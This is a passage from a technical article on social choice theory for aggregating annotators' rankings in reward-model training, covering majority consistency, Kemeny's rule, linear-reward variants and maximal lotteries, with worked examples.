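Breaking the tie in $P$, say in favour of whichever response comes first in the alphabet, only changes which second population causes the trouble. If the rule picks *a* in $P$, merge $P$ with one annotator who ranks *cab* and two who rank *acb*. Now *a* is the Condorcet winner of the small group, but *c* beats both its rivals by 5 to 4 in the union. If the rule picks *c*, merge $P$ with one *bca* and two *cba*, so that *c* is the Condorcet winner of the small group but *b* is the Condorcet winner of the union. So the proof doesn't need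 anonymity or neutrality. As Brandt and colleagues point out, it doesn't need full reinforcement either, only the requirement that shared winners still win.

Young and Levenglick had proved a more general version, which appeared in a journal in 1978. Take any $n$ annotators among whom every response loses to some other by majority vote. The rule has to pick something, say *a*, although *b* beats it by $k$ votes. Bring in a second population in which $n+k$ annotators put *a* first and *b* second, $n$ put *b* first and *a* second, and everyone agrees on the rest. Here *a* is the Condorcet winner. In the union the two leads cancel, which leaves *a* and *b* tied with each other and ahead of everything else. Young and Levenglick require a Condorcet rule to elect both responses in such a case, but reinforcement allows only *a*. (If $k$ is at least 2, giving *a* a lead of one vote in the second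 population makes *b* the outright Condorcet winner of the union.)

If a population has no Condorcet winner, some other group can therefore join it and overturn a result the two groups share. This can't happen when both populations have a Condorcet winner. If *a* beats every rival in both, its leads add up, so it also beats every rival in the union.

### From thirteen annotators to eight

In a 1988 book, Hervé Moulin gave a version of the theorem that needs 13 voters. The nine-annotator profile improves on this. At a lecture in Paris in June 2022, Moulin asked for the smallest number of voters sufficient to prove the theorem. Brandt and colleagues answered the question for exactly three responses. The smallest number depends on which conditions the rule must satisfy besides always electing the Condorcet winner.

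| Further conditions | Number of annotators from which no rule exists |
|---|---|
| shared winners must still win, though others may join them | 9 |
| reinforcement | 8 |
| reinforcement, anonymity and neutrality | 5 |

All three numbers are exact, since for each row Brandt and colleagues also exhibit a rule that works with one annotator fewer.

The proof for five annotators starts with two, one who ranks *abc* and one who ranks *bac*. If *c* were among the winners for this pair, it would have to remain a winner when an annotator who ranks *cab* joined them, but *a* is the Condorcet winner of the three. So *c* loses, and by symmetry *a* and *b* tie. The other three annotators rank *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and among them all three responses tie. Reinforcement therefore requires *a* and *b* to tie when the two groups are merged, but *a* is the Condorcet winner of the five, beating each of the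 others by 3 to 2.

Nobody has a human-readable proof for eight annotators without any symmetry assumption. Brandt and colleagues translated the conditions into a large logical formula and used a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to make such formulas true, to show that this formula cannot be true. The smallest contradictions they extracted involve hundreds of profiles. They give a readable proof for eight annotators if the rule is anonymous.

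The rule that works for up to seven annotators matters only because it shows that eight is the true threshold. It first applies *maximin*, which looks at each response's worst result against any rival and picks the response whose worst result is best. It then breaks ties with a table of points that Brandt and colleagues found by computer. The table treats the three responses differently, and for one of the six rankings the points also depend on the number of annotators. No one would train a reward model this way, and feedback datasets have far more than seven annotators.

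### Adding one annotator

Maximin does better when the second population is a single person. A rule suffers from the *no-show paradox* if a voter can get a result they like better by not voting. With human feedback, this would mean a vendor could serve an annotator better by deleting that annotator's rankings. Moulin proved, also in 1988, that with four or more candidates every rule that elects Condorcet winners and always names a single winner has this defect. His proof used 25 voters, and later work reduced the number to 12, which is the minimum.

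Moulin showed that with three candidates, maximin with a fixed order for breaking ties avoids the paradox. Brandt and colleagues assume that voters judge a set of tied winners by their favorite candidate in it, and that doubling the electorate doesn't change the result. Under these assumptions, they prove that any three-candidate rule that elects Condorcet winners and avoids the paradox must choose its winners from among those of maximin. If the rule is also continuous, it must be maximin itself.

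With three responses, a rule that follows the majority on each pair can guarantee that no annotator gets a worse result by taking part, but it can't guarantee that a response that wins in two separate groups will still win when the groups are merged. With four or more responses, which some developers ask annotators to rank, it can't guarantee either.

### Coherent majorities can still lose a pair

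Reinforcement fails only if some population's majorities are circular, but separability, the condition for pairs, can fail even when both populations have coherent majorities. For example, the first population could have three annotators who rank *abc* and two who rank *bca*, and the second could have three who rank *cab* and two who rank *bca*.

| Pair | First population | Second population | Merged |
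|---|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | 3–2 | 3–2 | 6–4 |
| *b* against *c* | 5–0 | 2–3 | 7–3 |
| *c* against *a* | 2–3 | 5–0 | 7–3 |

The majorities form the ranking *abc* in the first population and *cab* in the second. Both rankings put *a* above *b*, and so does a 6 to 4 majority of all ten annotators. But the merged majorities form a cycle, so any ranking has to contradict at least one of them. For three candidates, Condorcet proposed dropping the narrowest majority. Here that is the majority for *a* over *b*, and dropping it gives *bca*. The merged ranking therefore puts *b* above *a*, even though majorities in both populations and in the union prefer *a*.

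A different way of breaking the cycle would fix this pair but fail on another. By Smith's theorem, the only anonymous and neutral rules with full separability are scoring rules, and scoring rules don't always follow the pairwise majorities.

### Majorities when rewards are linear

Linear rewards add a further difficulty because they rule out many rankings. Ge and colleagues call this setting *linear social choice*. The reward for response $a$ is $r_\theta(a) = \theta \cdot x_a$, where $x_a$ is the response's feature vector and $\theta$ is a vector of weights. Each annotator ranks the responses by reward, using their own weights, which the developer doesn't know. The rule must return a *feasible* ranking, one that some choice of weights produces without ties.

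The majority ranking can be infeasible even when every annotator's own ranking is feasible. Ge and colleagues give an example with three annotators, three features and seven responses. Six of the responses are specialised, with a single non-zero feature equal to 1 or −1. The seventh is a compromise with the value 1/4 on all three features. Each annotator cares mostly about a different feature, so each ranks a different specialised response first and the compromise second. The compromise therefore beats every other response by at least 2 to 1. But its reward is a quarter of the sum of the weights, which is at most three quarters of the largest weight (ignoring signs), and one of the specialised responses has a reward equal to that largest weight, so no choice of weights can put the compromise first. Ge and colleagues therefore require pairwise majority consistency only when the majority ranking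 is feasible.

The usual training loss fails even this reduced condition, as Ge and colleagues also prove. Their first repair changes what the loss counts. Instead of adding a penalty for every annotator who disagrees with the model on a pair, it adds one penalty for every majority that does:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{maj}}(\theta) = \sum_{a \neq b} \mathbb{1}[\text{a majority prefers } a \text{ to } b]\;\ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big).$$

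The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The function $\ell$ never decreases as its argument grows, and it can fall below $\ell(0)$. If some weights produce the majority ranking, scaling them up widens every gap in reward and pushes every penalty towards its lowest possible value. Any other ranking reverses at least one majority pair, and the penalty for that pair stays at $\ell(0)$ or above. Minimising the loss therefore gives the majority ranking whenever that ranking is feasible.

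### The price of reading only majorities

The repaired loss treats a majority of 51% like a unanimous vote, so it can violate *Pareto optimality*, which requires the output to put *a* above *b* if every annotator prefers *a* to *b*. Every standard voting rule satisfies this requirement when all rankings are available, but Ge and colleagues prove that when rewards are linear, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can satisfy it.

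The proof again uses a compromise response, this time with four features, nine responses and five annotators. The compromise has the value 1/5 on every feature, and each of the other eight responses has a single feature equal to 1 or −1. The compromise beats each of the others by majority vote, but no weights can rank it first, so the rule has to put at least one of them above it. For each of the eight, Ge and colleagues construct a set of five rankings with exactly the same majority on every pair, in which all five annotators place the compromise above that response. The rule depends only on the majorities, so it produces the same ranking for all eight sets. In at least one set, it therefore ranks a response above the compromise even though all five annotators prefer the compromise.

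This failure also means that the rule is inconsistent under merging. If each annotator is treated as a population of one, a rule with pairwise majority consistency returns that annotator's own ranking, which is feasible by assumption. If the rule were also separable, merging the annotators one at a time would preserve every pairwise preference they all share, and the rule would be Pareto optimal. So a reward model trained only on which response the majority prefers in each pair can fail to preserve a preference shared by every group, however finely the developer divides the annotators.

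### Copeland scores with a guarantee for unanimity

Ge and colleagues' second repair starts from Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by their *Copeland score*, the number of other responses each one beats by majority vote. If the majorities form a ranking of $m$ responses, the scores are $m-1$, $m-2$ and so on down to 0, so the rule reproduces that ranking.

To fit this to linear rewards, they fill the ranking one place at a time, as in leximax plurality, with an extra constraint for unanimous pairs. They call the result *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, and it works as follows:

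1. List every pair that all the annotators order the same way. From here on, consider only feasible rankings that respect all these pairs. There is always at least one, because each annotator's own ranking qualifies.
2. Among the responses that such a ranking can put first, choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
3. Keep that response in first place, and fill second place from the responses that can still come second, again by Copeland score.
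4. Continue to the bottom.

A linear program can quickly check whether a response can take a given place in the ranking, because the conditions are linear inequalities of the form "the reward of *a* exceeds the reward of *b* by at least 1". Ranking $m$ responses takes on the order of $m^2$ such programs. The rule needs only the majority direction on each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, both of which a developer could estimate from a sample, so annotators don't have to give complete rankings.

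Ge and colleagues prove that, for a single population, the rule is Pareto optimal and follows the majority ranking whenever that is feasible. It also puts first any response that more than half the annotators rank first, and a winning response still wins if an annotator moves it up in their ranking.

However, the rule doesn't stay consistent when populations are merged, even in the weakest sense. Ge and colleagues show this with seven responses, *a* to *g*, and two populations, one of five annotators and one of three. The Copeland scores are as follows.

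| Population | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five annotators | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Three annotators | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With ties broken alphabetically, both populations produce the ranking *abcdefg*. When they merge, *b* has a score of 6 and *a* only 5, so *b* moves to the top.

This happens because Copeland scores ignore the size of a majority. In the group of five, *b* beats *a* by 4 to 1 but loses to *f* and to *g* by 3 to 2, which leaves it a point behind *a*. All three annotators in the other group prefer *b* to *f* and to *g*, so *b* beats both in the union. They prefer *a* to *b* by only 2 to 1, so *b* still beats *a* in the union, and it beats every other response as well. If each response has a feature of its own, every ranking is feasible and the linear rule coincides with Copeland's, so it fails on the same data.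 Both rules give the two populations the same ranking, and therefore the same winner and the same order of *a* and *b*, but merging the populations changes all three.

### Buying majorities with slack

Leximax Copeland depends on the assumption that some linear reward respects every unanimous pair. If none does, the rule can't fill even the first place. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the assumption and measure how far the annotators' preferences lie from anything linear. They give each response $a$ a personal adjustment $\varepsilon_a$, its *slack*, so that its reward becomes

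$$r(a) = \theta \cdot x_a + \varepsilon_a.$$

With enough slack, any ranking is possible. The method finds the weights and adjustments that minimize the total slack $\sum_a |\varepsilon_a|$ while ensuring that, whenever a majority prefers *a* to *b*, the reward of *a* exceeds that of *b* by at least a fixed margin $\eta$. The weights must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise scaling them up could meet the margin with less slack. This takes one linear program, whereas leximax Copeland needs a long series of them. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method first drops enough majority pairs to break every cycle, but never drops a unanimous pair. A Condorcet winner loses to no alternative, so it isn't part of any cycle and still comes first.

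The slack belongs to particular responses, so it can't be used to score a response that no annotator has seen. A developer can deploy only the weights, which on their own may violate the majorities that the slack was added to preserve. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second program that also penalizes the weights for every pair on which they fall short of the margin without slack. A parameter sets how much this penalty counts relative to total slack.

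The researchers tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts group statements for people who disagree. For each of the dataset's 2,710 questions, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. In each trial, the researchers drew 500 questions, fitted the weights and counted how many unanimous and majority preferences the weights alone reversed.

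| Method | All pairs reversed | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack, with a charge on the weights | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The 16.12% reduction in the abridged result is the difference in percentage points between 17.51 and 1.39, so the second program removes more than nine tenths of the violations. The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because Nasipuri and colleagues counted violations on the same pairs they used for fitting, and each statement had 768 features. Bradley–Terry training had the same features and pairs, so the gap between the methods is real, but it doesn't show how often the weights would follow majorities on new statements.

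None of this makes the method consistent under merging. The rewards with slack always put a Condorcet winner first, so the impossibility applies to them as to any other majoritarian rule. With the nine annotators, the method has to drop one of the three majority pairs in $P$. If it drops the preference for *a* over *b*, it ranks *bca*, and *b* comes first in both $P$ and $Q$ but not in their union. If it drops another pair, replacing $Q$ with one of the alternative groups of three produces the same failure.

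### Giving up consistency instead

A majoritarian can accept all of this and answer that reinforcement is the condition to abandon. In the nine-annotator example, *b*'s win in $P$ shows little support for *b*, since *a* and *c* also win there and four of the six annotators in $P$ prefer *a* to *b*. The rule had to return something for a population with circular preferences, and reinforcement makes that forced result count after $Q$ is added. The preference for *a* over *b* in $P$ remains after the merge, and it outweighs the opposite preference in $Q$. On this view, $Q$ adds information about how to resolve the circle, and electing *a* is the right way to use it.

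Majoritarians can add that the conflict arises only when a population has no Condorcet winner, which is rare in elections. Foley and Maskin cite a study of 185 American ranked-choice elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. All but two had a Condorcet winner, as did all but one of 155 similar elections in New South Wales. Foley and Maskin attribute this largely to the left–right spectrum. If voters favour candidates closer to their own position, the middle voter's favourite beats every rival.

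This evidence transfers only partly to language models. Annotators judge responses on accuracy, tone, length and caution, and these criteria may not line up on a single scale as political candidates tend to. The argument also covers only shared winners, not shared pairs. In the example with ten annotators, neither population had circular preferences, so the rule that drops the narrowest majority did not have to override a majority in either one. After the merge, it still reversed a pair on which the majorities in both populations agreed. Reward training uses the whole order of the responses, so this reversal is harder to dismiss than a change of winner after a tie.

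Young and Levenglick chose a less drastic solution. Their impossibility result applies to winners, so they instead required consistency for complete rankings, which they regarded as intuitively less stringent. Copeland's rule fails this requirement too because it ignores the size of each majority, but a majoritarian rule can take those sizes into account.

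## Choosing the ranking with the fewest disagreements

The rule that Young and Levenglick settled on comes from John Kemeny, who wanted a way to find the consensus of a group of experts. Kemeny defined a distance between rankings, which amounts to the number of pairs they order differently. The rankings *abc* and *bca*, for example, are two apart, because they disagree about *a* and *b* and about *a* and *c*. *Kemeny's rule* picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the annotators' rankings. For a ranking $\sigma$ and a population $P$, that total is

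$$D_P(\sigma) = \sum_{i \in P} d(\sigma,\sigma_i) = \sum_{a \text{ above } b \text{ in } \sigma} \#\{b \succ a\}.$$

The second sum counts the annotators who disagree with $\sigma$ on each pair, so the rule needs only pairwise comparisons.

The rule never ranks *b* directly above *a* when a majority prefers *a*, because swapping the two would lower the total number of disagreements without affecting any other pair. A Condorcet winner therefore always comes first, since otherwise it could swap places with the alternative directly above it and lower the total. The rule also has pairwise majority consistency, because a ranking that follows the majority on every pair has the fewest possible disagreements on each, so the rule chooses it.

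Ranking consistency takes one line. Merging adds the counts, so

$$D_{P+Q}(\sigma) = D_P(\sigma) + D_Q(\sigma),$$

and if some ranking minimises both terms, the rankings that minimise the sum are exactly those that minimise both. The argument uses nothing but addition, so it still works when annotators have compared only some of the pairs.

Additivity alone doesn't make a rule majoritarian. Kemeny left open whether to minimise the total distance or the total squared distance, by analogy with the median and the mean. Squared distances also add up across populations, so under either version a ranking chosen by every population is still chosen after they merge. But when three annotators rank *abc* and two rank *bca*, the squared version returns *bac*, with a total of 5 against 8 for *abc*, although *a* is the Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick chose the median because, unlike the mean, it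 respects Condorcet's principle.

### What singles out Kemeny's rule

Young and Levenglick prove that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral rule that has ranking consistency and meets a Condorcet condition with two parts:

- if a majority prefers *a* to *b*, no winning ranking puts *b* directly above *a*;
- if *a* and *b* tie in a majority vote and are neighbours in a winning ranking, the ranking with the two exchanged also wins.

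The theorem needs the part about ties. Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, points out that later writers often state the theorem with a weaker condition, for instance that a Condorcet winner must come first. Kemeny's rule with the Borda count as a tie-break is a counterexample to that version. If one annotator ranks *abc* and another *bca*, Kemeny's rule ties *abc*, *bac* and *bca* at two disagreements each, and the Borda count selects *bac*. This rule is neutral and still puts Condorcet winners first. It also keeps shared rankings, since Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, prove that breaking ties by a further additive score preserves ranking consistency.

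Young and Levenglick begin their proof by using the tie condition to show that only the majority margins can matter. Let $P$ and $P'$ have the same margin on every pair, and let $R$ have the opposite margins. Every pair is then tied in $P+R$ and in $P'+R$, so exchanging neighbours repeatedly shows that every ranking wins in both. Now merge $P$, $P'$ and $R$. By ranking consistency, the result is $F(P)$ if we group the annotators as $P$ and $P'+R$, and $F(P')$ if we group them as $P'$ and $P+R$, so $F(P) = F(P')$.

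Lederer derives Kemeny's rule and the positional scoring rules from one set of conditions. These are all *bivariate scoring rules*, in which an annotator who puts *a* in place $k$ and *b* in a lower place $l$ adds $s(k,l)$ points to every ranking that has *a* above *b* and subtracts the same number from every ranking that has *b* above *a*. The ranking with the most points wins. Kemeny's rule sets $s(k,l)$ to 1 for every pair of places, and the positional scoring rule with points $s_1, \dots, s_m$ sets $s(k,l) = s_k - s_l$.

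Lederer proves that these are exactly the rules that satisfy ranking consistency, anonymity, neutrality, continuity, a minimal respect for a lone annotator's preferences, and *local agenda consistency*. The last condition requires that if some responses are next to each other in a winning ranking, their order also wins when only those responses are ranked.

Kemeny's rule and the scoring rules treat responses outside the set to be ranked differently. In Lederer's example, three annotators have *abcd*, two have *bcda* and two have *cdab*, and only *a*, *b* and *c* are to be ranked. The Borda counts from the full rankings are 11, 12 and 13, which gives *cba*, and *c* stays above *a* if *b* is dropped from the list. Kemeny's rule gives *abc*, but dropping *b* moves *c* above *a*, because four of the seven annotators prefer *c* to *a*. However, Kemeny's rule ignores where annotators put *d*, which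 can change the Borda result.

Adding either property to the list of conditions determines which kind of rule to use. Positional scoring rules are the only bivariate rules under which removing a response never reorders the rest. Kemeny's rule is the only bivariate rule that is unaffected by anything outside the set, and the only one that always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

### Twenty annotators

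For the nine annotators, Kemeny's rule avoids the conflict between majorities and consistency because the rankings it selects for $P$ and $Q$ don't overlap. In $P$, the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab* tie at 8 disagreements each, and the other three have 10. In $Q$, the rule selects *bac*. Ranking consistency therefore places no constraint on the union, where the rule selects *abc*, with the Condorcet winner *a* first.

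The drawback is that an option that wins in both populations can lose when they are merged, even without ties. Suppose one population has four annotators with *abc*, five with *bca* and four with *cab*, and another has four with *bac* and three with *abc*. The number of disagreements for each possible output is as follows.

| Output | Thirteen annotators | Seven annotators | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
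| *abc* | 18 | 4 | **22** |
| *acb* | 23 | 11 | 34 |
| *bac* | 21 | **3** | 24 |
| *bca* | **16** | 10 | 26 |
| *cab* | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| *cba* | 21 | 17 | 38 |

Kemeny's rule gives *bca* for the thirteen and *bac* for the seven, so *b* comes first in both. For all twenty it gives *abc*. After the merge *b* is no longer first, which violates reinforcement, and *a* is above *b* even though *b* was above *a* in both populations' rankings, which violates separability. The ranking *abc* wins because it has fairly few disagreements in both populations, while each population's own winning ranking has many in the other.

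The majoritarian reply to the nine-annotator example also applies here. Eight of the thirteen annotators prefer *a* to *b*, and among all twenty, *a* beats every other alternative by 11 to 9.

Very strong agreement on a pair of responses survives merging. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) proves that, with $m$ responses, every Kemeny ranking puts *x* above *y* if the share of annotators who prefer *x* exceeds $1 - 1/m$. If two populations both exceed this threshold, so does their union, and *x* stays above *y*. The Borda count has the same threshold, so a developer who cares mainly about lopsided pairs gets no better guarantee by switching from Borda to Kemeny's rule.

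### The most likely ranking

Kemeny's rule is also the answer to a statistical question. Condorcet supposed that the candidates have a correct order and that a voter judges each pair correctly with some probability $p > 1/2$, independently of the other pairs. If $\sigma$ is the correct ranking and population $P$ has made $N$ judgements, the probability of the data is

$$p^{\,N - D_P(\sigma)}\,(1-p)^{\,D_P(\sigma)},$$

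which falls as the number of disagreements rises. The ranking that makes the data most probable, called the *maximum likelihood estimate*, is therefore Kemeny's. *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (2020) obtains a matching result for voters who rank only some of the candidates: the most likely ranking is the one with the most pairwise agreements.

This view explains where the consistency comes from. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, consider any rule that picks the output $s$ under which the votes are most probable. If the votes are independent given $s$, then

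$$\Pr(P+Q \mid s) = \Pr(P \mid s)\,\Pr(Q \mid s),$$

and an output that maximises both factors maximises the product. Taking logarithms turns the product into the kind of sum that scoring rules and Kemeny's rule maximise. Conitzer and colleagues prove that, for neutral rules that return rankings, the two descriptions coincide: such a rule is a maximum likelihood estimator for some model of the voters' errors exactly when it adds up a score for each vote and each possible ranking.

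Conitzer and Sandholm use the argument in reverse to test voting rules. If a rule gives the same output for two separate groups but a different one for the combined group, no model with independent, identically distributed votes can justify that rule. Copeland's rule, maximin and two other well-known rules fail the test, both when they choose a winner and when they produce a ranking.

The *single transferable vote* repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. If two groups produce the same ranking under this rule, their union does too, but if they share only a winner, the union may elect a different one. Suppose three voters in one group rank *cab*, four *abc* and six *bac*. After *c* drops out, *a* beats *b* by 7 to 6. In a second group with *b* and *c* interchanged, *a* wins again. But in the union, *a* has eight first places while *b* and *c* have nine each, so *a*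 drops out first.

A rule's estimate determines which agreements between populations survive merging. *Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato, 2011) proves the link between likelihood and scores for outputs of any kind, and describes a model, due to Young, that leads to the Borda count. In this model, a voter ranks the best candidate above each rival with probability $p$ and orders the rivals among themselves by tossing a coin. The most likely best candidate is then the one with the highest Borda count. Because this estimator scores single candidates, a winner shared by two populations still wins after they are merged, whereas Kemeny's estimator scores whole rankings and preserves only shared rankings. Bradley–Terry training estimates a complete list of rewards, so its guarantee covers only identical lists.

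If annotators from one vendor judge pairs correctly more often than others do, each of their disagreements with a ranking gets a larger weight in the likelihood, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is their probability of judging a pair correctly. As with scoring rules, if the populations separately produce the same ranking, merging them with these weights still produces it.

Conitzer and Sandholm find the assumption that a correct ranking exists most sensible for tasks such as selecting documents. It fits better when annotators check answers for factual errors than when they disagree about how blunt an answer should be. Young, in *Optimal Group Decisions*, thinks the choice of rule need not depend on whether a correct ranking exists. Under suitable conditions, looking for a fair compromise between people's values leads to the same method as looking for the best guess at the truth, and Condorcet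 had outlined that method.

### Linear Kemeny

A reward model that is linear in features can't produce every ranking, so Ge and colleagues search over its weights instead. Their *linear Kemeny* rule chooses

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{a \neq b} \#\{a \succ b\}\;\mathbb{1}\big[r_\theta(b) > r_\theta(a)\big].$$

This has the form of an ordinary training loss, except that each disagreement adds a penalty of 1, however large the gap in reward. Ge and colleagues prove that the rule keeps ranking consistency and pairwise majority consistency, for the same reasons that ordinary Kemeny does.

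Unlike ordinary Kemeny, the rule is not Pareto optimal. The counterexample has six annotators, seven features and twenty responses, whose order depends on seven inequalities between the weights: $\theta_1 > \theta_2$, $\theta_2 > \theta_3$, and so on up to $\theta_7 > \theta_1$. No weights satisfy all seven. Every annotator's weights satisfy $\theta_1 > \theta_2$, and each annotator's violate a different one of the other six. But $\theta_1 > \theta_2$ decides the order of only one pair of responses, while each of the others decides the order of three, so the ranking with the fewest disagreements violates $\theta_1 > \theta_2$ and reverses a pair that all six annotators order the same way.

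Violating $\theta_1 > \theta_2$ produces 6 disagreements on its one pair and 3 on each of the other six inequalities, where one annotator dissents, for a total of 24. Violating any other inequality instead produces 15 disagreements on its three pairs and 15 on the remaining five inequalities, for a total of 30. Linear Kemeny therefore reverses the pair on which all six annotators agree. That pair occupies the top two places, so the response that everyone ranks first comes second.

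An obvious fix is to allow only weights that respect every unanimous pair, as leximax Copeland does, but Ge and colleagues prove that ranking consistency then fails. Once $\theta_1 > \theta_2$ is required, the six annotators' own rankings tie at 30 disagreements each. A second population has three annotators. Two of them hold one of those six rankings, and the third's ranking violates only $\theta_1 > \theta_2$. The rule returns the two annotators' ranking for this population, so both populations support that ranking.

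When the populations are merged, however, the annotators no longer agree unanimously on the order of the top pair, so the constraint no longer applies. The shared ranking has 34 disagreements and the dissenter's has 32, so the dissenter's ranking wins. One annotator out of nine has reversed a pair on which the other eight agree. Disagreement counts still add across populations, but the set of permitted rankings now depends on the annotators, and merging can enlarge it. None of the rules that Ge and colleagues examine combines ranking consistency, pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality.

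### The cost of the search

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A computer can check every ranking of ten responses, but twenty responses have more than two quintillion rankings.

Many real cases are easier. Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues (2012) show in *Consensus ranking under the exponential model* that an exact search is manageable when opinions cluster around one ranking, though in the worst case it has to go through every possible ranking. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) lists several kinds of structured preferences that make Kemeny winners easy to find, including some that generalise the left–right spectrum. These shortcuts don't apply when annotators disagree in many unrelated ways, which is also when the choice of rule matters most.

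The only method Ge and colleagues mention for linear Kemeny is brute force, which means computing the total number of disagreements for every ranking and checking whether some weights produce that ranking. The usual training methods follow the slope of the loss, which doesn't help here because a small change in the weights usually leaves the number of disagreements unchanged. A smooth convex penalty would allow ordinary training, but it would fail on majorities as the usual loss does, and Ge and colleagues prove that it also loses Pareto optimality.

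Approximate searches can also break ranking consistency, because the proof relies on finding the exact minimum in each population. A heuristic that finds a ranking only close to the minimum may return the same ranking for both populations but a different one for their union. If exact searches give the same ranking for both populations, a developer can skip the search on the merged data. However, the rankings will rarely match for long lists of responses, where the search is slowest.

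## Randomising between responses with maximal lotteries

Kemeny's rule respects majorities and satisfies a form of consistency by returning whole rankings, but finding the best ranking can take too long to be practical. A rule that returns a lottery over responses can also do both, and a computer can find the lottery quickly. Kreweras proposed such a rule in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

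### Voting as a game

The *margin* of $x$ over $y$ in a population $P$ is the number of annotators who prefer $x$ minus the number who prefer $y$:

$$M_P(x,y) = \#\{x \succ y\} - \#\{y \succ x\}.$$

The margins for all pairs form a square table, the *margin matrix*. This matrix defines a game in which two players each pick a response without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose response is more popular wins the margin from the other. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should pick it. If the majorities are circular, every response loses to some other, so a good player randomises, as in rock-paper-scissors.

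A lottery $p$ picks response $x$ with probability $p(x)$. It is a *maximal lottery* if it doesn't lose on average to any response:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,M_P(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } y.$$

Such a lottery doesn't lose to any other lottery either, because the margin against a lottery is an average of margins against single responses. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and a linear program finds one. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery picks it with probability 1.

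When three responses form a cycle, the probability of each is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose *a* beats *b* by 2 votes, *b* beats *c* by 4, and *c* beats *a* by 4. The lottery gives *a* and *b* 40% each and *c* 20%. Against *a*, for example, the lottery draws *b* 40% of the time, which loses by 2 votes, and *c* 20% of the time, which wins by 4, so the average margin is zero.

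### Why a shared lottery survives

Merging two populations adds their margins. If $p$ is maximal in both $P$ and $Q$, then for every response $y$

$$\sum_x p(x)\,M_{P+Q}(x,y) = \sum_x p(x)\,M_P(x,y) + \sum_x p(x)\,M_Q(x,y) \ge 0,$$

so $p$ is maximal in the union. This is population-consistency. The proof also works if the developer gives the populations different weights, or if some annotators have compared only some pairs.

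The guarantee for maximal lotteries also holds for approximate ones, unlike the guarantee for Kemeny's rule. If a lottery wins at least 49% of comparisons against every response in each population, it also does so in the union. A developer can therefore check a candidate lottery in each population separately and know how it will do in the union.

A merged population may have maximal lotteries that neither original population had. Suppose one population has three annotators, who rank the responses *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and another has three annotators with the reversed rankings. In each population, the only maximal lottery gives every response a probability of one third. Merging them makes every margin zero, so every lottery becomes maximal. Brandl and colleagues use such opposed electorates to show that maximal lotteries fail a stricter condition, which allows the merged population only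 the lotteries that were maximal in both. The failure is rare, because there is only one maximal lottery when the number of annotators is odd and each of them ranks all the responses.

Maximal lotteries need the size of the margins to be population-consistent. Kreweras's original version isn't, because it used only the winner of each pair. Suppose that in one population *a* beats *b* by 3, *b* beats *c* by 1 and *c* beats *a* by 1, while in another *b* beats *a* by 1, *c* beats *b* by 3 and *a* beats *c* by 3. Kreweras's version gives one third to each response in both populations. When the populations are merged, *a* beats both other responses by 2 and wins outright.

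### The nine annotators again

In population $P$ of the nine-annotator example, the majorities form a cycle with equal margins, so the maximal lottery gives *a*, *b* and *c* a probability of one third each. In $Q$ it picks *b* with certainty, and in the union it picks *a* with certainty. In the impossibility proof for majoritarian rules, *b* was a joint winner in $P$, but picking *b* with certainty is not a maximal lottery there because *a* beats *b* by 4 to 2. The two populations therefore have no maximal lottery in common, so population-consistency does not constrain the result for the union.

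So *b* has a positive probability in both populations but zero probability after they merge. The reverse can also happen. Of the ten annotators used earlier to show that majority rules can lose a shared pair, *a* is the Condorcet winner among the first five and *c* among the other five. Merging the two groups gives the same margins of 2, 4 and 4 as above, so the probability of *b* rises from zero in both groups to 40%.

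Population-consistency is thus a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. If both populations have the same Condorcet winner, any majoritarian rule will still select it after a merge. Maximal lotteries also preserve a mixture of responses that both populations share, but two populations with circular majorities will hardly ever produce exactly the same probabilities.

A related guarantee applies to every merger. Let $p$ be a maximal lottery for $P$ and $q$ one for the union. On average, $q$ doesn't lose to $p$ in the union, and $p$ doesn't lose to $q$ in $P$. Subtracting the margins in $P$ from those in the union shows that $q$ doesn't lose to $p$ among the annotators in $Q$. These newcomers therefore like $q$, on average, at least as much as $p$, the lottery they would have got by staying away. Maura-Rivero and colleagues list this property, *participation*, among the advantages of maximal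 lotteries. It holds even when $Q$ is a single annotator, so in this sense maximal lotteries avoid the no-show paradox.

In the nine-annotator example, when *a* for certain replaces the old lottery, the three annotators in $Q$ lose a one-third chance of *b*, their favourite as a group, and a one-third chance of *c*, which they all rank last. They prefer *b* to *a* by only 2 to 1 but *a* to *c* by 3 to 0, so as a group they prefer *a* for certain to the old lottery.

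### Near-copies of a response

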